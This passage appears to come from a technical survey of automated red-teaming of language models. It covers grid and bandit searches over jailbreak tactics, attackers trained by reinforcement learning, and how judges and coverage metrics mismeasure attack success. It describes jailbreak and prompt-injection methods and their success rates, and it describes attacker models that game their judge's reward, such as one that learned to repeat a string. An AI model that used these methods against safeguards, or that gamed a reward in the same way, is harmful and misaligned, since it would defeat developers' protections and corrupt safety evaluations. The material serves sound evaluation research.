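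To test the homework tutor that must not give final answers, the tester draws a grid with school subjects as rows and disguises as columns, such as a play, a translation exercise and a quiz show. Each cell holds the best attack of its kind so far. In each cycle, a model takes an attack from one cell and rewrites it to suit another. The new version replaces the attack already there only if a judge finds it more effective. A weak history attack disguised as a translation exercise therefore stays in the grid even if mathematics attacks disguised as plays work far better, and it may later lead to a useful attack. Comparing attacks also lets the judge give partial credit, because it can rank two that both failed.

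Searching a grid needs only black-box access, but the attacker has to query the target for every cell, including those where the target is strong. People also have to choose the rows and columns in advance, so the grid leaves out any disguise they didn't think of.

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the bank Capital One (2026) start from a much larger collection of known material. It comes from an earlier project, WildTeaming, which gathered about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics from the internet and combined them at random into instructions for an attacker model. Choosing one request and two tactics gives more than eight trillion possible combinations, so Zymet and colleagues wanted to learn which were worth trying.

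The system uses a bandit algorithm, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler with many machines has to divide the coins between the one that has paid best and others that might pay better. In each trial, the system draws 500 random combinations. A tiny neural network, with 2,201 adjustable numbers in the basic version, estimates how likely each combination is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is. The system then draws a random score for each combination from a bell curve set by those two values and picks the highest, so it sometimes chooses an uncertain combination over one that looks more likely to succeed. The attacker model, Mixtral, turns the chosen combination into an attack, a safety classifier judges the reply, and the system updates the network with the result.

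The system never reuses a combination that has succeeded, so it has to learn from similar ones. The network takes embeddings of the request and tactics as input, so a success with one fraud request raises its estimate for similar requests. When the researchers substituted embeddings that group similar meanings less well, the system learned more slowly and succeeded less often.

A single setting controls how much the system explores. The table gives the number of successful attacks in 10,000 trials, with the number of distinct harmful requests among them in parentheses.

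| Target | Random combinations | Bandit, cautious setting | Bandit, aggressive setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,521 (2,408) | 3,626 (3,021) | 5,673 (2,613) |
| Llama-3-70B | 876 (864) | 1,552 (1,321) | 4,500 (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,830 (1,763) | 2,465 (2,240) | 5,579 (1,900) |

On Llama-3-70B, the aggressive setting produced almost three times as many successes as the cautious one but covered fewer distinct requests. A tester who wanted to know how many subjects the model mishandles would therefore prefer the cautious setting, despite its lower success rate. The aggressive setting narrowed the range of tactics much less than the range of requests, with 2,933 different tactics among its 4,500 successes. Zymet and colleagues suggest that the targets' training guards against requests on some subjects better than others, but that this protection varies little with how a request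 is disguised.

A run took 10 to 12 hours and used 70 to 120 hours of GPU time, depending on the target. In a separate test with up to 150 attempts at each HarmBench request, the aggressive setting succeeded on 93% of requests against Llama-3-70B. The best competing method scored 67% and Rainbow Teaming 24%, but Zymet and colleagues took those figures from an earlier paper and did not rerun the methods. Their system can only recombine documented tactics, while they say other methods can learn new ones.

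### Training the attacker

Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker's own weights to make successful prompts more likely. OpenAI trained GPT-Red this way, as Perez and colleagues did with one version of their 2022 attacker. Most of the work happens in training, before the first real attack, and the trained attacker can then produce a good attempt in one go.

Developers would like to train such an attacker once and give it any goal. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tried this at NVIDIA in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 36,000 prompts, covering goals such as making a model produce insults or threats. Training used the target's replies but not its weights. On goals from training, the average success rate rose from 34% to 85%. On new goals, such as getting a model to write malware or to recommend software packages that don't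 exist, it rose only from 21% to 29%, though another version of the attacker reached 38%.

The drop from 85% to 29% somewhat overstates the difficulty of new goals, because a language model with a written rubric judged the familiar goals, while simple pattern-matching programs judged the new ones. For some new goals, the instructions had drifted so far from the original description that neither the trained nor the untrained attacker scored at all. But success on some new goals peaked before training ended, which suggests that the attacker was becoming too specialized.

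Reinforcement learning suffers badly from uninformative refusals. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the attacker write a group of attacks on the same request and compares them with one another. The weight that attack i receives in training, called its advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the average reward of the group and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If one attack in a group of 16 succeeds, it gets an advantage of nearly 4, and each failure gets about −0.25. The training then pushes the attacker strongly toward the lone success. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the attacker learns nothing from the whole group.

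*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), an earlier paper with the same setup as the experiment on neighboring attacks, reports that the share of groups with the mixture of successes and failures that GRPO needs rose from 39% at the start of training to 89% by the end. An attacker that occasionally breaks its target from the start can thus improve quickly, but one that faces a much stronger target may never start improving.

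Hu and colleagues built RED-TTT for requests where attacks rarely succeed. It trains the attacker during the attack, separately for each request. In each of 15 rounds, the attacker writes eight prompts and adjusts its weights based on the target's responses. Hu and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no reward with a graded one that combines a classifier's confidence that the reply is harmful with ratings of how specific and convincing it is, so eight refusals can still receive different scores. They also changed how prompts are weighted in training (the advantage) to concentrate on the best ones, because an attack needs only one success. The best prompts from earlier rounds stay in the training set.

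With 120 attempts each, RED-TTT had an average success rate of 72%, compared with 56% for independent sampling. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most capable of the four targets, the rates were 64% and 47%. In the one case measured, an attacker that didn't learn needed about 17 times as many attempts to match RED-TTT.

The improvement depends on several parts together. In the same case, RED-TTT succeeded on 66% of requests and independent sampling on 49%. Switching back to the ordinary GRPO advantage lowered RED-TTT's success rate to 50%, and removing either the classifier's confidence or the saved prompts lowered it to 46%. The method also needs an attacker whose weights the tester can change, and it discards what it has learned before moving to the next request.

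### Mode collapse

Attackers trained with a reward only for success tend to repeat themselves, a problem known as mode collapse. Another attack of a familiar kind gets the same reward as a new kind of attack and is much easier to find. *CoFiBreak* (2026) describes attackers with high success rates that keep producing near-duplicates for the same harmful request. A developer may learn about only one weakness from a thousand such successes.

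Tava measured the effect in three training runs in which a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defender trained against each other. At intervals, the attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 test requests, and Tava calculated the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request. After 24 updates, that distance had fallen to 61–63% of its original value, while the share of requests on which the first attack beat the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two runs, the attacks became as much as 66% more varied by this measure before they converged.

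Tava attributes the narrowing of attacks to a reward that counts only success, combined with the small advantage that attacks have when they resemble earlier successes. That advantage guides the search toward attacks that work, but it also concentrates the search on similar ones. To test whether the attacks narrowed because the defender learned to refuse some of them, Tava's follow-up held the defender fixed. The attacks narrowed sooner, to 50% of their original spread after 12 updates, compared with 89% when the defender kept learning. Each condition had only one run, so the exact figures may not hold up. If the pattern does, narrowing will come soonest when a tester attacks a finished model that doesn't change during the test, as is usual before a release.

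A coverage-guided fuzzer avoids this problem almost automatically by discarding inputs like "bat" and "cap". An attacker on a language model needs another way to decide whether two attacks are essentially the same, and embeddings are an imperfect one. *CoFiBreak* points out that the embeddings of two attacks that use the same trick can be far apart merely because the attacks ask for different things. Tava avoided that error by comparing only attacks on the same request, but found that changes in attack length still explained part of the decline.

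Rewarding attackers for variety helps only sometimes. Padmakumar and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone made successful attacks slightly less varied than the untrained model's. When they added a reward for diversity, some runs produced attackers that were both more varied and better at new goals, while others collapsed and produced very poor attackers. *CoFiBreak* rewards the attacker for using different strategies, as classified by a language model, and for varying the content in ways that don't depend on the request. It found 1.6 to 2 times as many successful detailed strategies as the best rival method, for about $24 in fees per training run. But its list of strategies is fixed before training, so it can't add new kinds of attack as they appear.

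## How does an automated attacker know that it has succeeded?

All the search methods described so far depend on a judge, which is the rule, classifier or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. A fuzzer hardly needs one, because a crash is unmistakable. But when a chatbot gives harmful help, it only produces more text, which the judge has to distinguish from a refusal, a joke or nonsense. A bad judge misdirects the search and distorts the success rate that the tester reports.

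### Checking what the system did

The most dependable judges are short programs that look for a definite event. If the attacker wants a chatbot to reveal a password, the program searches the reply for it. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, describe a bank's system for attacking financial chatbots. It detects a leaked system prompt by looking for any eight consecutive words from the original.

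Prompt injection suits such checks because the attacker usually wants the agent to do something. AgentDojo, a public test environment with simulated email, travel and messaging tools, checks after each run whether the agent carried out the planted task. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) also judges attacks from the record of the agent's actions and the state of the environment afterwards. In OpenAI's browser example, one can check whether the agent sent the resignation letter. Harmful advice leaves no such trace, so a judge has to assess the answer itself. Whether an answer about poisons would help a poisoner depends on whether it is relevant, complete and correct, and few people are qualified to judge that.

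Programs that check whether an attack succeeded also make mistakes. Nasr and colleagues ran a prompt injection contest in AgentDojo and found that the automatic check sometimes failed, so human judges ruled on contestants' appeals. In one of the bank's tests, the attacker has to write a given piece of personal data, such as a phone number, in a form that a detector overlooks. The attacker can also get past the detector by leaving the number out, which shouldn't count as a success. Checking for an exact text match catches this, but also rejects successful attempts where the number is in unusual characters. Liu and colleagues tried a more flexible check, which transcribed an image of the text before looking for a match, but it still missed 19% of the values that were present. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 missed 3.5%, but took about 11 times as long.

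A yes-or-no check also gives a search little guidance. In their automated search, Nasr and colleagues had a critic model rate each attempt from 1 to 10 to show the attacker which ideas were promising, but they counted an attempt as a success only if it passed AgentDojo's own check. A critic that scores attempts too highly therefore wastes queries but can't add false successes to the results.

### Judging what a reply says

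Early jailbreak studies often used keyword rules, which count any reply as a success unless it contains a stock refusal such as "I cannot help with that." These rules take little compute and always classify the same reply the same way, but a model can fail to help without refusing.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attack's reported success rate depends on the judge. The researchers ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests and three judges: a keyword rule, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a language model with a scoring rubric. One attack translated the requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu, and translated the replies back into English. Its success rate was 96.0% according to the keyword rule, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the rubric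 judge. The researchers read the replies from one model and found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request.

That attack ranked first of eight under the keyword rule and the classifier, and last under the rubric judge. But the classifier was stricter than the rubric judge on an attack that wraps requests in layers of fiction. That attack's success rate was 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the rubric judge.

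The rubric came from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A language model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate each of 1,361 replies and compared their median rating with the automated scores. Keyword matching overrated the replies by an average of 0.484 on the 0-to-1 scale, and StrongREJECT by 0.012. A commercial moderation classifier underrated them by 0.161, since it looks for offensive content and dangerous instructions can be perfectly polite.

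*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled replies. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and StrongREJECT came second on both. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set, but only 64.7% of the successes it reported there were real. The JADES team built the first set, which might have favored their judge, but JADES also came first on the second set, which a rival team built.

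### Answers that are no use to anyone

An "empty" jailbreak gets a model to comply without producing anything useful. Souly and colleagues began studying the problem after trying to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. The published example appeared to show the start of bomb-making instructions. They ran the attack themselves, read the full replies, and found that most were empty or incoherent.

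Researchers who suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable tested 37 of them in two ways. They first applied the jailbreaks to harmful requests sent to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so any drop in the quality of its answers had to reflect lost ability. They then applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions sent to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to damage the answers most. A judge that checks only for refusals will therefore tend to overrate the attacks that most reduce answer quality.

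StrongREJECT checks whether a reply is specific and convincing, but a reply can be both and still be wrong. For *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 replies in which models gave a deliberately false answer to a harmful request instead of refusing. StrongREJECT counted 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks, and four other methods counted between 57% and 82%.

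Wu and colleagues built a judge called SEAV that divides a reply into steps and searches the web for evidence on each one. It also checks that the steps are in a workable order and rates whether someone could follow them to achieve the harmful goal. SEAV counted 42.2% of the false answers as successes. Some of those verdicts may be right, because nobody checked that each answer was false. In another test, the researchers put the steps of harmless how-to guides in an impossible order. SEAV then rejected 61.0% of the guides it had originally passed, while StrongREJECT rejected only 1.5%.

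SEAV also rejected many replies that existing datasets label as successful jailbreaks: 51.0% of those sampled from JailbreakBench, 34.7% from WildGuardMix and 22.1% from GPTFuzz, but none of the 77 from JailbreakQR. No independent expert determined whether SEAV or the original labels were correct in these cases.

Checking facts is expensive. SEAV costs about $200 per 1,000 replies, while Souly and colleagues could run and score a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 of their requests for less than a dollar. At SEAV's price, judging the replies to the 256,000 queries that GCG uses to optimize one suffix would cost about $51,000. Wu and colleagues suggest having a cheap judge screen the replies first, though they haven't tested this.

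Correctness can also be the wrong standard for judging an attack. A developer may want a model to refuse every request for a biological weapon, and Wu and colleagues accept that any answer to such a request, even a wrong one, can count as a failure. A wrong answer is of little use to the attacker today, but it shows that the refusal training failed, and a more capable model might have answered correctly.

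### When almost every attempt fails

Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts against a strong safeguard and 10 of them (0.1%) succeed. The judge correctly flags all 10 but also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 failures, or about 100. About 100 of the 110 reported successes are therefore false, even though the judge is right 99% of the time.

This problem gets worse as safeguards improve. If 10% of the attempts had succeeded, the same judge would have reported 1,000 real successes and only 90 false ones. A 1% error rate is also optimistic. The lowest false positive rate in Mu's comparison was 3.9%, which would produce about 390 false successes in the original example. JADES achieved that rate on a dataset where people had labeled 22% of the replies as successful jailbreaks, so false alarms made up a much smaller share of its reported successes than they would against a strong safeguard.

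A tester can ask people to read the 110 flagged replies, which is far less work than reading 10,000. A second automated judge could review them with even less work. If that judge also wrongly flagged 1% of failures, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's, about one false success would remain.

Judges tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The judges did little better than chance. On replies to undisguised requests, for example, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for one target model and 58% for another. Mu found that the same classifier agreed with people on 88.3% of an ordinary mixture of replies. The two results are compatible because replies that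 have already fooled one judge are unusually hard, and those are the replies a second judge would have to review. Averaging the judges' scores didn't solve the problem, and for some requests nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong answer.

### Attackers that exploit the judge

An attacker can benefit from a judge's errors without being designed to. Best-of-N, a simple method that sends randomly altered versions of a request, made up to 10,000 attempts per request in the *Coin Flip* experiments, and the judge could wrongly flag any of the replies as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but it fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that were really harmful. *Coin Flip* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

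The danger is greater when the attacker uses the judge's score as its reward, because the search then favors whatever the judge overrates. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they trained an attacker against StruQ, a defense against prompt injection. The attacker chose both the word it wanted the model to print and the text around it, and its score rose with the probability that the model would print that word. It learned to repeat one string many times, which scored highly because language models tend to continue a repetition, so the high score was not evidence about the defense.

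Judges can also report a success when the target fails in a different way from the one the attacker was aiming for. Liu and colleagues give the example of an attacker trying to get a recipe for chocolate cake from a chatbot. The chatbot instead reveals someone's email address and phone number, and the judge reports a success because the leak is serious. Training on that verdict would teach the attacker to pursue leaks when asked for recipes. In records of their own attacks, the researchers picked out 274 suspicious successes that Opus 4.8 had reported, and one researcher confirmed by hand that all of them were false. Because they selected suspicious cases, the number doesn't show how common the error is.

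They also trained a small, fast model to copy Opus's verdicts, which raised its agreement with Opus from 52.7% to 92.3%. High agreement with Opus is weak evidence that the small model judges attacks correctly, because a perfect copy would have accepted all 274 false successes. A different judge, which received the text of the policy the attack was supposed to break, rejected 223 of them.

One way to keep an attacker on its assigned goal is to multiply the parts of the score instead of adding them. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) uses the reward

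a × (c + d) / 200,

where a, c and d rate from 0 to 10 how relevant, harmful and detailed the reply is. A very harmful and detailed reply on the wrong subject scores 0. If the reward were a simple average of the three ratings, the same reply would get two-thirds of the maximum.

Another precaution is to use different judges for training and for the final count. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) did this and also had people check the results. In some training runs, Padmakumar and colleagues took the much greater risk of having the model under attack judge whether the attacks had worked.

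### What an attack success rate counts

Suppose a tester tries to make the homework tutor reveal the answers to 50 questions, with 20 attempts at each. Of the 1,000 attempts, 30 succeed, and these are spread over 10 questions. The tester could truthfully report any of these rates:

| Rate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | Successful attempts out of all attempts | 30 of 1,000, or 3% |
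| Per goal within N attempts | Goals with at least one success in N attempts | 10 of 50, or 20%, for N = 20 |
| Universal | Goals on which one fixed jailbreak works | 4 of 50, or 8%, if the best single disguise works on four questions |

The per-goal rate depends heavily on the attack budget. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

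1 − (1 − p)^N.

An attack that works 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Real goals differ in difficulty, so applying the formula to an average success rate can mislead. For the tutor, the formula predicts success on 46% of the questions within 20 attempts, but the actual figure was 20% because the successes were concentrated on the easier questions.

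In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, about 0% to 44% of submissions against a defended model succeeded, depending on the model and the defense. Yet participants broke all 29 combinations of model, defense and task that the researchers also attacked automatically. The same contest could therefore support a company's claim that its defense usually works and a critic's claim that it doesn't stop a determined group.

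The more attempts an attacker makes, the more likely its judge is to report a false success. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of failures will report a success for 39.5% of goals within 50 attempts, even if no attempt works. They also sent 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model without a jailbreak. When they sent each request once, none of their three judges reported any successes. When they sent each request 100 times, the keyword rule reported success for 100% of requests, the classifier for 80% and the rubric judge for 50%. One of the researchers read the replies informally and estimated the rate at about 42%, so much of the increase was probably real.

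### When two rates can be compared

A red team that only wants an example of a failure can ignore these rates, because one reply that an expert confirms is enough. But researchers also use success rates to argue that one model is safer than another or that a new attack is better than an old one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that the evidence often doesn't support such conclusions.

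The researchers treat a measured success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the attacker's goals, the resources allowed and the definition of success. Comparing two success rates is meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which the researchers call conceptual coherence, and the measured rates reflect those probabilities accurately, which they call measurement validity. For example, comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate would lack conceptual coherence, even if doctors had measured both carefully.

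They found much the same mistake in a 2023 study of Generation Exploitation, an attack that changes the settings a model uses to choose its words. The study reported success rates of 89% for this attack and 31% for GCG. But for each request, Generation Exploitation produced 392 replies, eight at each of 49 settings, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while GCG produced only one. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, 392 replies will include at least one success about 98% of the time. The two figures therefore can't show which attack is better.

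Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at most settings, which suggests that the advantage came mainly from repetition. They also took 160 unmodified requests from another study and sent each one to the smaller model 50 times, at a setting that makes replies more random. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that study had succeeded on 88%, though that study used a different judge. They conclude that a new jailbreak that uses many attempts should have to beat sending the unmodified request the same number of times.

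Measurement can also go wrong before the attack starts, if the requests aren't harmful. That set of 160 included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model could reasonably answer.

Even with identical requests and budgets, a judge may make different errors on different models. If α is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge catches and f is the share of failures that it wrongly flags, the expected measured rate is

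tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge is equally accurate on two equally safe models but makes one look less safe. Attacks succeed 50% of the time on both models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first model, it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%. They also cite published results in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge put the success rate of one attack at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%.

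A tester who knows t and f can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − f) / (t − f).

The correction works well when successes are common but becomes unreliable against a strong safeguard, because even a small uncertainty about f can be larger than the true success rate. In the example with 10,000 attempts, if the tester knows only that the judge wrongly flags between 0.9% and 1.1% of failures, the number of false successes could be from about 90 to 110, a range twice as large as the number of real successes.

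## Can anyone measure how much of a model has been tested?

An attack success rate measures only the attacks that a tester made. When the rate is low, the attacks a developer has to worry about are the ones nobody tried. Software engineers address this problem by measuring code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests run. Coverage clearly showed that fuzzing had missed most of GStreamer.

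Line coverage can give such a warning because a program has a fixed number of lines, so the percentage that tests have run is meaningful. That percentage rises only when a test runs new lines. It also has some connection to failures, since tests can't find bugs in code they never run. A coverage measure for AI models would likewise need a known total, a count that rises only with new behavior, and some ability to predict where failures remain. Researchers have looked for one in the network's internal activity and in the meaning of the prompts.

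### Counting neurons

Line coverage itself is useless here, because a neural network runs nearly the same code whatever its input is. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input was enough to run 100% of the code in most of the systems they tested. They proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a small unit that combines numbers from other units and passes on a number of its own, called its activation. For a set of test inputs T and a threshold t, neuron coverage is

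NC(T, t) = (neurons whose activation exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (all neurons).

If a network has 1,000 neurons and the test inputs push 300 of them above the threshold at least once, its neuron coverage is 30%. The single inputs that each ran all the code covered less than 10% of the neurons.

Pei and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. One neuron responds to noses and another to the color red, and the network mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. Random test pictures will rarely include such a face, so the tester will probably miss the error. The example is meant to show why coverage matters, but it also shows a weakness in the measure. An ordinary face activates the nose neuron and a red car activates the red neuron, so those two pictures cover both neurons without revealing the mistake. Similarly, "#R4" runs the faulty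 line of the label printer but prints correctly.

The DeepXplore tool altered images both to raise neuron coverage and to make several models trained for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors in 15 models. In one case, a driving model steered into a guardrail when the image was made slightly darker. Because the tool searched for both coverage and disagreement, these errors alone don't show how much raising coverage helped to find them.

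High neuron coverage is also very easy to reach. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) cites an experiment in which 25 random images brought coverage close to 100% in a network that reads handwritten digits, though 25 images are far too few to test such a network thoroughly.

Odena and Goodfellow wanted a measure that would be harder to exhaust. Their program, TensorFuzz, works like a coverage-guided fuzzer, but it records the network's activations, often only those near the output, instead of which lines of code run. It keeps an input as new if its activations are farther than a chosen distance from every set already recorded. In one test, they trained a digit reader with a deliberately flawed formula that could produce an invalid number on rare inputs. No image in the dataset triggered the fault, but TensorFuzz quickly found inputs that did.

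This measure rises when a test puts the network in a new state, but nobody knows how many states a network can reach. The number also depends on how far apart two states must be to be treated as distinct. A tester could report that a search had found 5,000 states, or that new ones had become rare, without knowing whether 5,000 was most of them or a tiny fraction.

### Does higher coverage mean fewer failures?

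Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, examined 100 image classifiers. They trained 25, attacked each with three methods, and produced the other 75 by retraining each classifier separately on the successful attacks from each method. The project took over 6,100 hours of GPU time. For every model, they measured how many neurons a standard set of test images covered. They compared this with the model's CLEVER score, which estimates how much an image has to change before the model misclassifies it.

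Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with that score, between −0.16 and −0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1. If anything, the models that the test images covered more fully were slightly easier to fool. But this compares different models, and a developer usually has one model and wants to know whether better tests would improve it. The retrained models are more relevant to that question. Among them, larger increases in coverage from adding the successful attacks to the test images did not go with larger gains in robustness.

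Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They altered training images at random, kept those that a model misclassified, and separated the ones that activated new neurons from the ones that didn't. Then they retrained models on each group. They found no significant difference on eleven measures of quality, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. They could have missed a small benefit from activating new neurons, since the lowest p-values are not far from the usual cutoff of 0.05.

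Coverage was also a poor guide for finding failures. Yang and colleagues found significantly more misclassified images by following the gradient than by following coverage. They also describe earlier work by other researchers, in which rewarding a gradient search for raising neuron coverage made it worse at finding failures.

### Neuron coverage in language models

All of that evidence comes from image classifiers, most of them much smaller than a chatbot. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tested five neuron-based measures on four open language models. They started with 1,500 ordinary queries and added either 500 paraphrases of queries already in the set or 500 jailbreaks. A good measure should barely change when the paraphrases are added. In the models' attention layers, which relate different parts of a text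 to one another, neuron coverage rose by an average of 3.2% with the paraphrases and 15.2% with the jailbreaks.

The researchers then trained a small classifier to recognize jailbreaks from the number of active neurons in each attention layer. It averaged 93.6% accuracy on three of the models when tested on ordinary questions and jailbreaks, including kinds of jailbreak that were not in its training data.

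This is useful to someone building an input filter, but it is weak evidence of how thoroughly a model has been tested. A detector classifies each prompt separately by whether it resembles known jailbreaks. A measure of coverage has to describe a whole set of tests, especially what the set leaves out. Suppose a tester attacks the homework tutor with 500 versions of the same play about an answer key. A good detector might recognize all of them, but the tester would have tried only one disguise.

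It is also unclear what the active neurons were responding to. Two of the three models had no safety training, so the jailbreaks had no trained refusals to overcome. The detector still reached 95.2% and 91.7% on those models, compared with 93.9% on Llama 2, which had safety training. Zhou and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks stand out in the two models without it partly because they use unusual templates and instructions. If so, a tester could raise coverage by writing unusual prompts.

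The most favorable evidence comes from a small trial in which GPT-4 rewrote jailbreaks for Llama 2 over five rounds. The researchers chose which rewrites to develop further either by the coverage they added or at random. By the fifth round, there were 32 successful jailbreaks with coverage and 12 with random selection. Activity inside the network may therefore help guide a search, as it did in TensorFuzz, even if it doesn't show how much is left to find.

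*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tester can easily inflate neuron-based measures by adding harmless requests, which test no safeguard. Adding everyday instructions to a set of harmful requests raised the average of five such measures by 21.6% on one benchmark and 43.3% on another. On the first benchmark, basic neuron coverage could barely rise because the original requests had already brought it to 99% or more in all three models.

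One of those models was Llama 2. Zhou and colleagues had measured its neuron coverage at 51% in the attention layers and 77% in the other main type of layer, using the same threshold and many more prompts. The two teams used different prompts and probably recorded activations at different points in the network. Testers also choose the threshold, which Zhou and colleagues set anywhere from 0.1 to 50 depending on the model. A figure of 99% therefore means little unless the tester also reports which numbers inside the model counted as neurons and how large they had to be to count as covered.

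Wei and colleagues limit the effect of harmless prompts by ignoring most of the network's activity. They record activations for 100 harmful prompts and extract the 64 directions in which the activations vary most, treating each direction as a rough "safety concept". In the simplest of their six measures, a test set covers a concept if at least one prompt scores high enough on it. Adding harmless requests to the first benchmark raised the average of the six measures by only 0.8%.

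But the total now comes from the 100 prompts. If none of them is about fraud, the 64 directions may not reflect fraud. A test set could then approach full coverage without any requests about it. A percentage measured on one model also doesn't apply to others. Requests from the first benchmark covered 49% of the concepts in Llama 2 and 99% in a Qwen model. All these measures require white-box access.

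### Grids of risks and techniques

Testers can classify prompts by what is requested and how, without looking inside the network. Rainbow Teaming uses a grid of risk types and attack styles. Such a grid keeps a search varied and also provides a measure of coverage, the share of cells that contain an attack. For the homework tutor, five subjects and four disguises make 20 cells, so a tester with attacks in 15 of them can report 75% coverage.

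That figure depends on what a tester has to do to fill a cell. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes an attacker built around a published list of ways to construct a prompt injection, with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. In each scenario, the attacker writes an injection for every sub-technique and reworks the ones that fail. In AgentDojo, it succeeded at least once with more than 90% of the techniques against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, while no rival attacker exceeded 65%.

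Damianakis and Psounis count a technique as covered only when it has worked. This is a sensible way to compare attackers on the same target, but it would be misleading as a measure of how thoroughly someone had tested the target. A model that resisted all 132 sub-techniques in every scenario would score 0%, and so would a model that nobody had attacked. To tell these apart, a developer also needs to count what the attacker tried.

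Counting the techniques tried has its own weakness, because a technique counts as tried whether it was attempted once or a thousand times. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. When the testers restricted the attacker to a single technique, turn injection, the model withstood it in only 36%. The broader search had evidently not exhausted that technique.

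Lists of techniques also leave out combinations. The median injection template in existing collections combines three techniques from the list, whereas Damianakis and Psounis used one sub-technique per injection. There are 5,984 ways to choose three techniques from 34, and a tester could try every technique separately without trying any of those combinations.

### A percentage of what?

Unlike the lines of a program, the things a person could ask a language model, and the ways of asking them, have never been fully listed. Whoever draws up a grid of requests and ways of asking therefore also decides the total against which test coverage is measured.

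*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of attack types to audit public benchmarks. The researchers, who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had a language model extract attacks from 932 papers. They grouped these into 507 types, including some they added themselves, and sorted the types into the grid's 24 cells. The four rows are the attacker's goals: harmful text, misuse of the model's tools, stolen information or a disrupted service. The six columns are ways to get past a defense, such as persuasion, disguised text or instructions planted in outside data.

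Three major benchmarks together covered at most six of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench covered four, two of them only partially. AgentDojo and InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 prompt injection cases, each covered the other two. Three more benchmarks added no new cells.

Suppose someone divides each cell into four narrower ones. If the existing tests fall in only one quarter of each covered cell, they now cover 6 of 96 cells, or about 6%, even though no test has changed. Splitting rows or columns can also raise the percentage, although Iyer and colleagues write that it can only lower it. Most of the covered cells are in the row for harmful text. If that row were split into one for weapons and one for hate speech, and HarmBench tested both in the same four ways, the benchmarks would cover 10 of 30 cells, or about 33%. Merging cells changes the percentage even more.

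| What counts as a cell | Cells covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Each way past a defense | 5 of 6 | 83% |
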